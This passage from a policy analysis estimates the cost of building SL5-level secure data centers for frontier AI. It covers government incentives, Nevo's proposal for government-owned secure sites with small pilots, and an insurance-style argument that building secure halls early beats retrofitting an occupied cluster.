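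A rule that applied to every leading developer would remove much of this disadvantage without public money, because each would pay about 6 percent more and none would fall behind the others. But foreign developers might not follow the rule, and the companies would need a way to check one another's buildings, which makes the lack of an outside check more serious. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the U.S. government should treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to private business decisions.

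Governments could also offer incentives other than cash. Thiergart suggests cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a certain security level. Electricity for a one-gigawatt cluster costs about $590 million a year, so a discount would have to exceed half the bill to cover the yearly cost of secure construction. An exemption that brought the cluster into use four months sooner might be worth more, provided the chips would otherwise have been idle.

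Brundage favors shared research on secure software and chip features that every company could use. If governments and philanthropists funded it, no single developer would have to bear the full cost. The research would address some of the security gaps that spending on physical protection can't, though it wouldn't make physical protection much cheaper.

### Nevo's plan for government sites

Nevo gives a much larger figure, "tens of billions in funding," for his proposal that the US government and private companies jointly build full-scale SL5 data centers. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

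That total covers entire facilities, not just the added cost of security. An ordinary one-gigawatt cluster costs $38 billion without any special security. Mistaking that $38 billion for the added cost would give a share of 50 percent instead of 6 percent.

The total cost still matters to a government that doesn't own a frontier cluster. Congress would have to approve money for chips, buildings and power as well as shielding, so a lack of funds could stop the program even if the security share were tiny. The total matters less to a private developer that intends to buy the cluster anyway.

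Nevo would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them. The pilots would give staff practice, test the technology and provide emergency space for a model that turned out to need protection. At Epoch AI's prices, a 1 MW pilot would cost about $38 million, not counting security and engineering. The engineering could cost far more, but a pilot would still let the government learn whether the design works before committing tens of billions of dollars.

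He wants the effort to take two or three years and to focus on making SL5 an option. Companies wouldn't have to use the new measures immediately, so they could avoid slowing their research until their models became important enough to justify the slowdown.

### The cost of starting late

AI Lab Watch also claims that reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years is "likely prohibitively expensive." The author says in a footnote that this is based on impressions from conversations with security specialists, and the post gives no cost estimate to support it.

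For construction alone, the claim looks too strong. If a developer in a hurry paid three times the central increment, the bill would be $7.1 billion and the security share about 16 percent. That is less than the cost of leaving the cluster idle for a year.

The claim is more plausible if the developer has to rebuild a cluster that it is already using. If the work shut down the whole site for 18 months, the idle time would cost almost $12 billion, five times the central increment, excluding construction costs. The developer could reduce the loss by rebuilding one hall at a time or by building and moving to a new secure site, but either would take longer or require more power. And if the chips lacked the necessary security features, the developer would have to wait for new ones, however much it was willing to pay.

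These costs make early construction look like insurance. In the central case, building secure halls from the start adds $1.58 billion, and the developer can leave the shielded racks for later. If it waits, it may have to pay the same $1.58 billion plus almost $12 billion for the shutdown. Building early is then cheaper on average if the chance of needing SL5 during the life of the site is more than about 12 percent:

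*$1.58 billion ÷ ($1.58 billion + $11.85 billion) ≈ 12%*

The threshold would be higher if the developer could rebuild in stages, or if the final SL5 standard required a different design from the one already built. It would be lower if demolition and rushed work made later construction more expensive.
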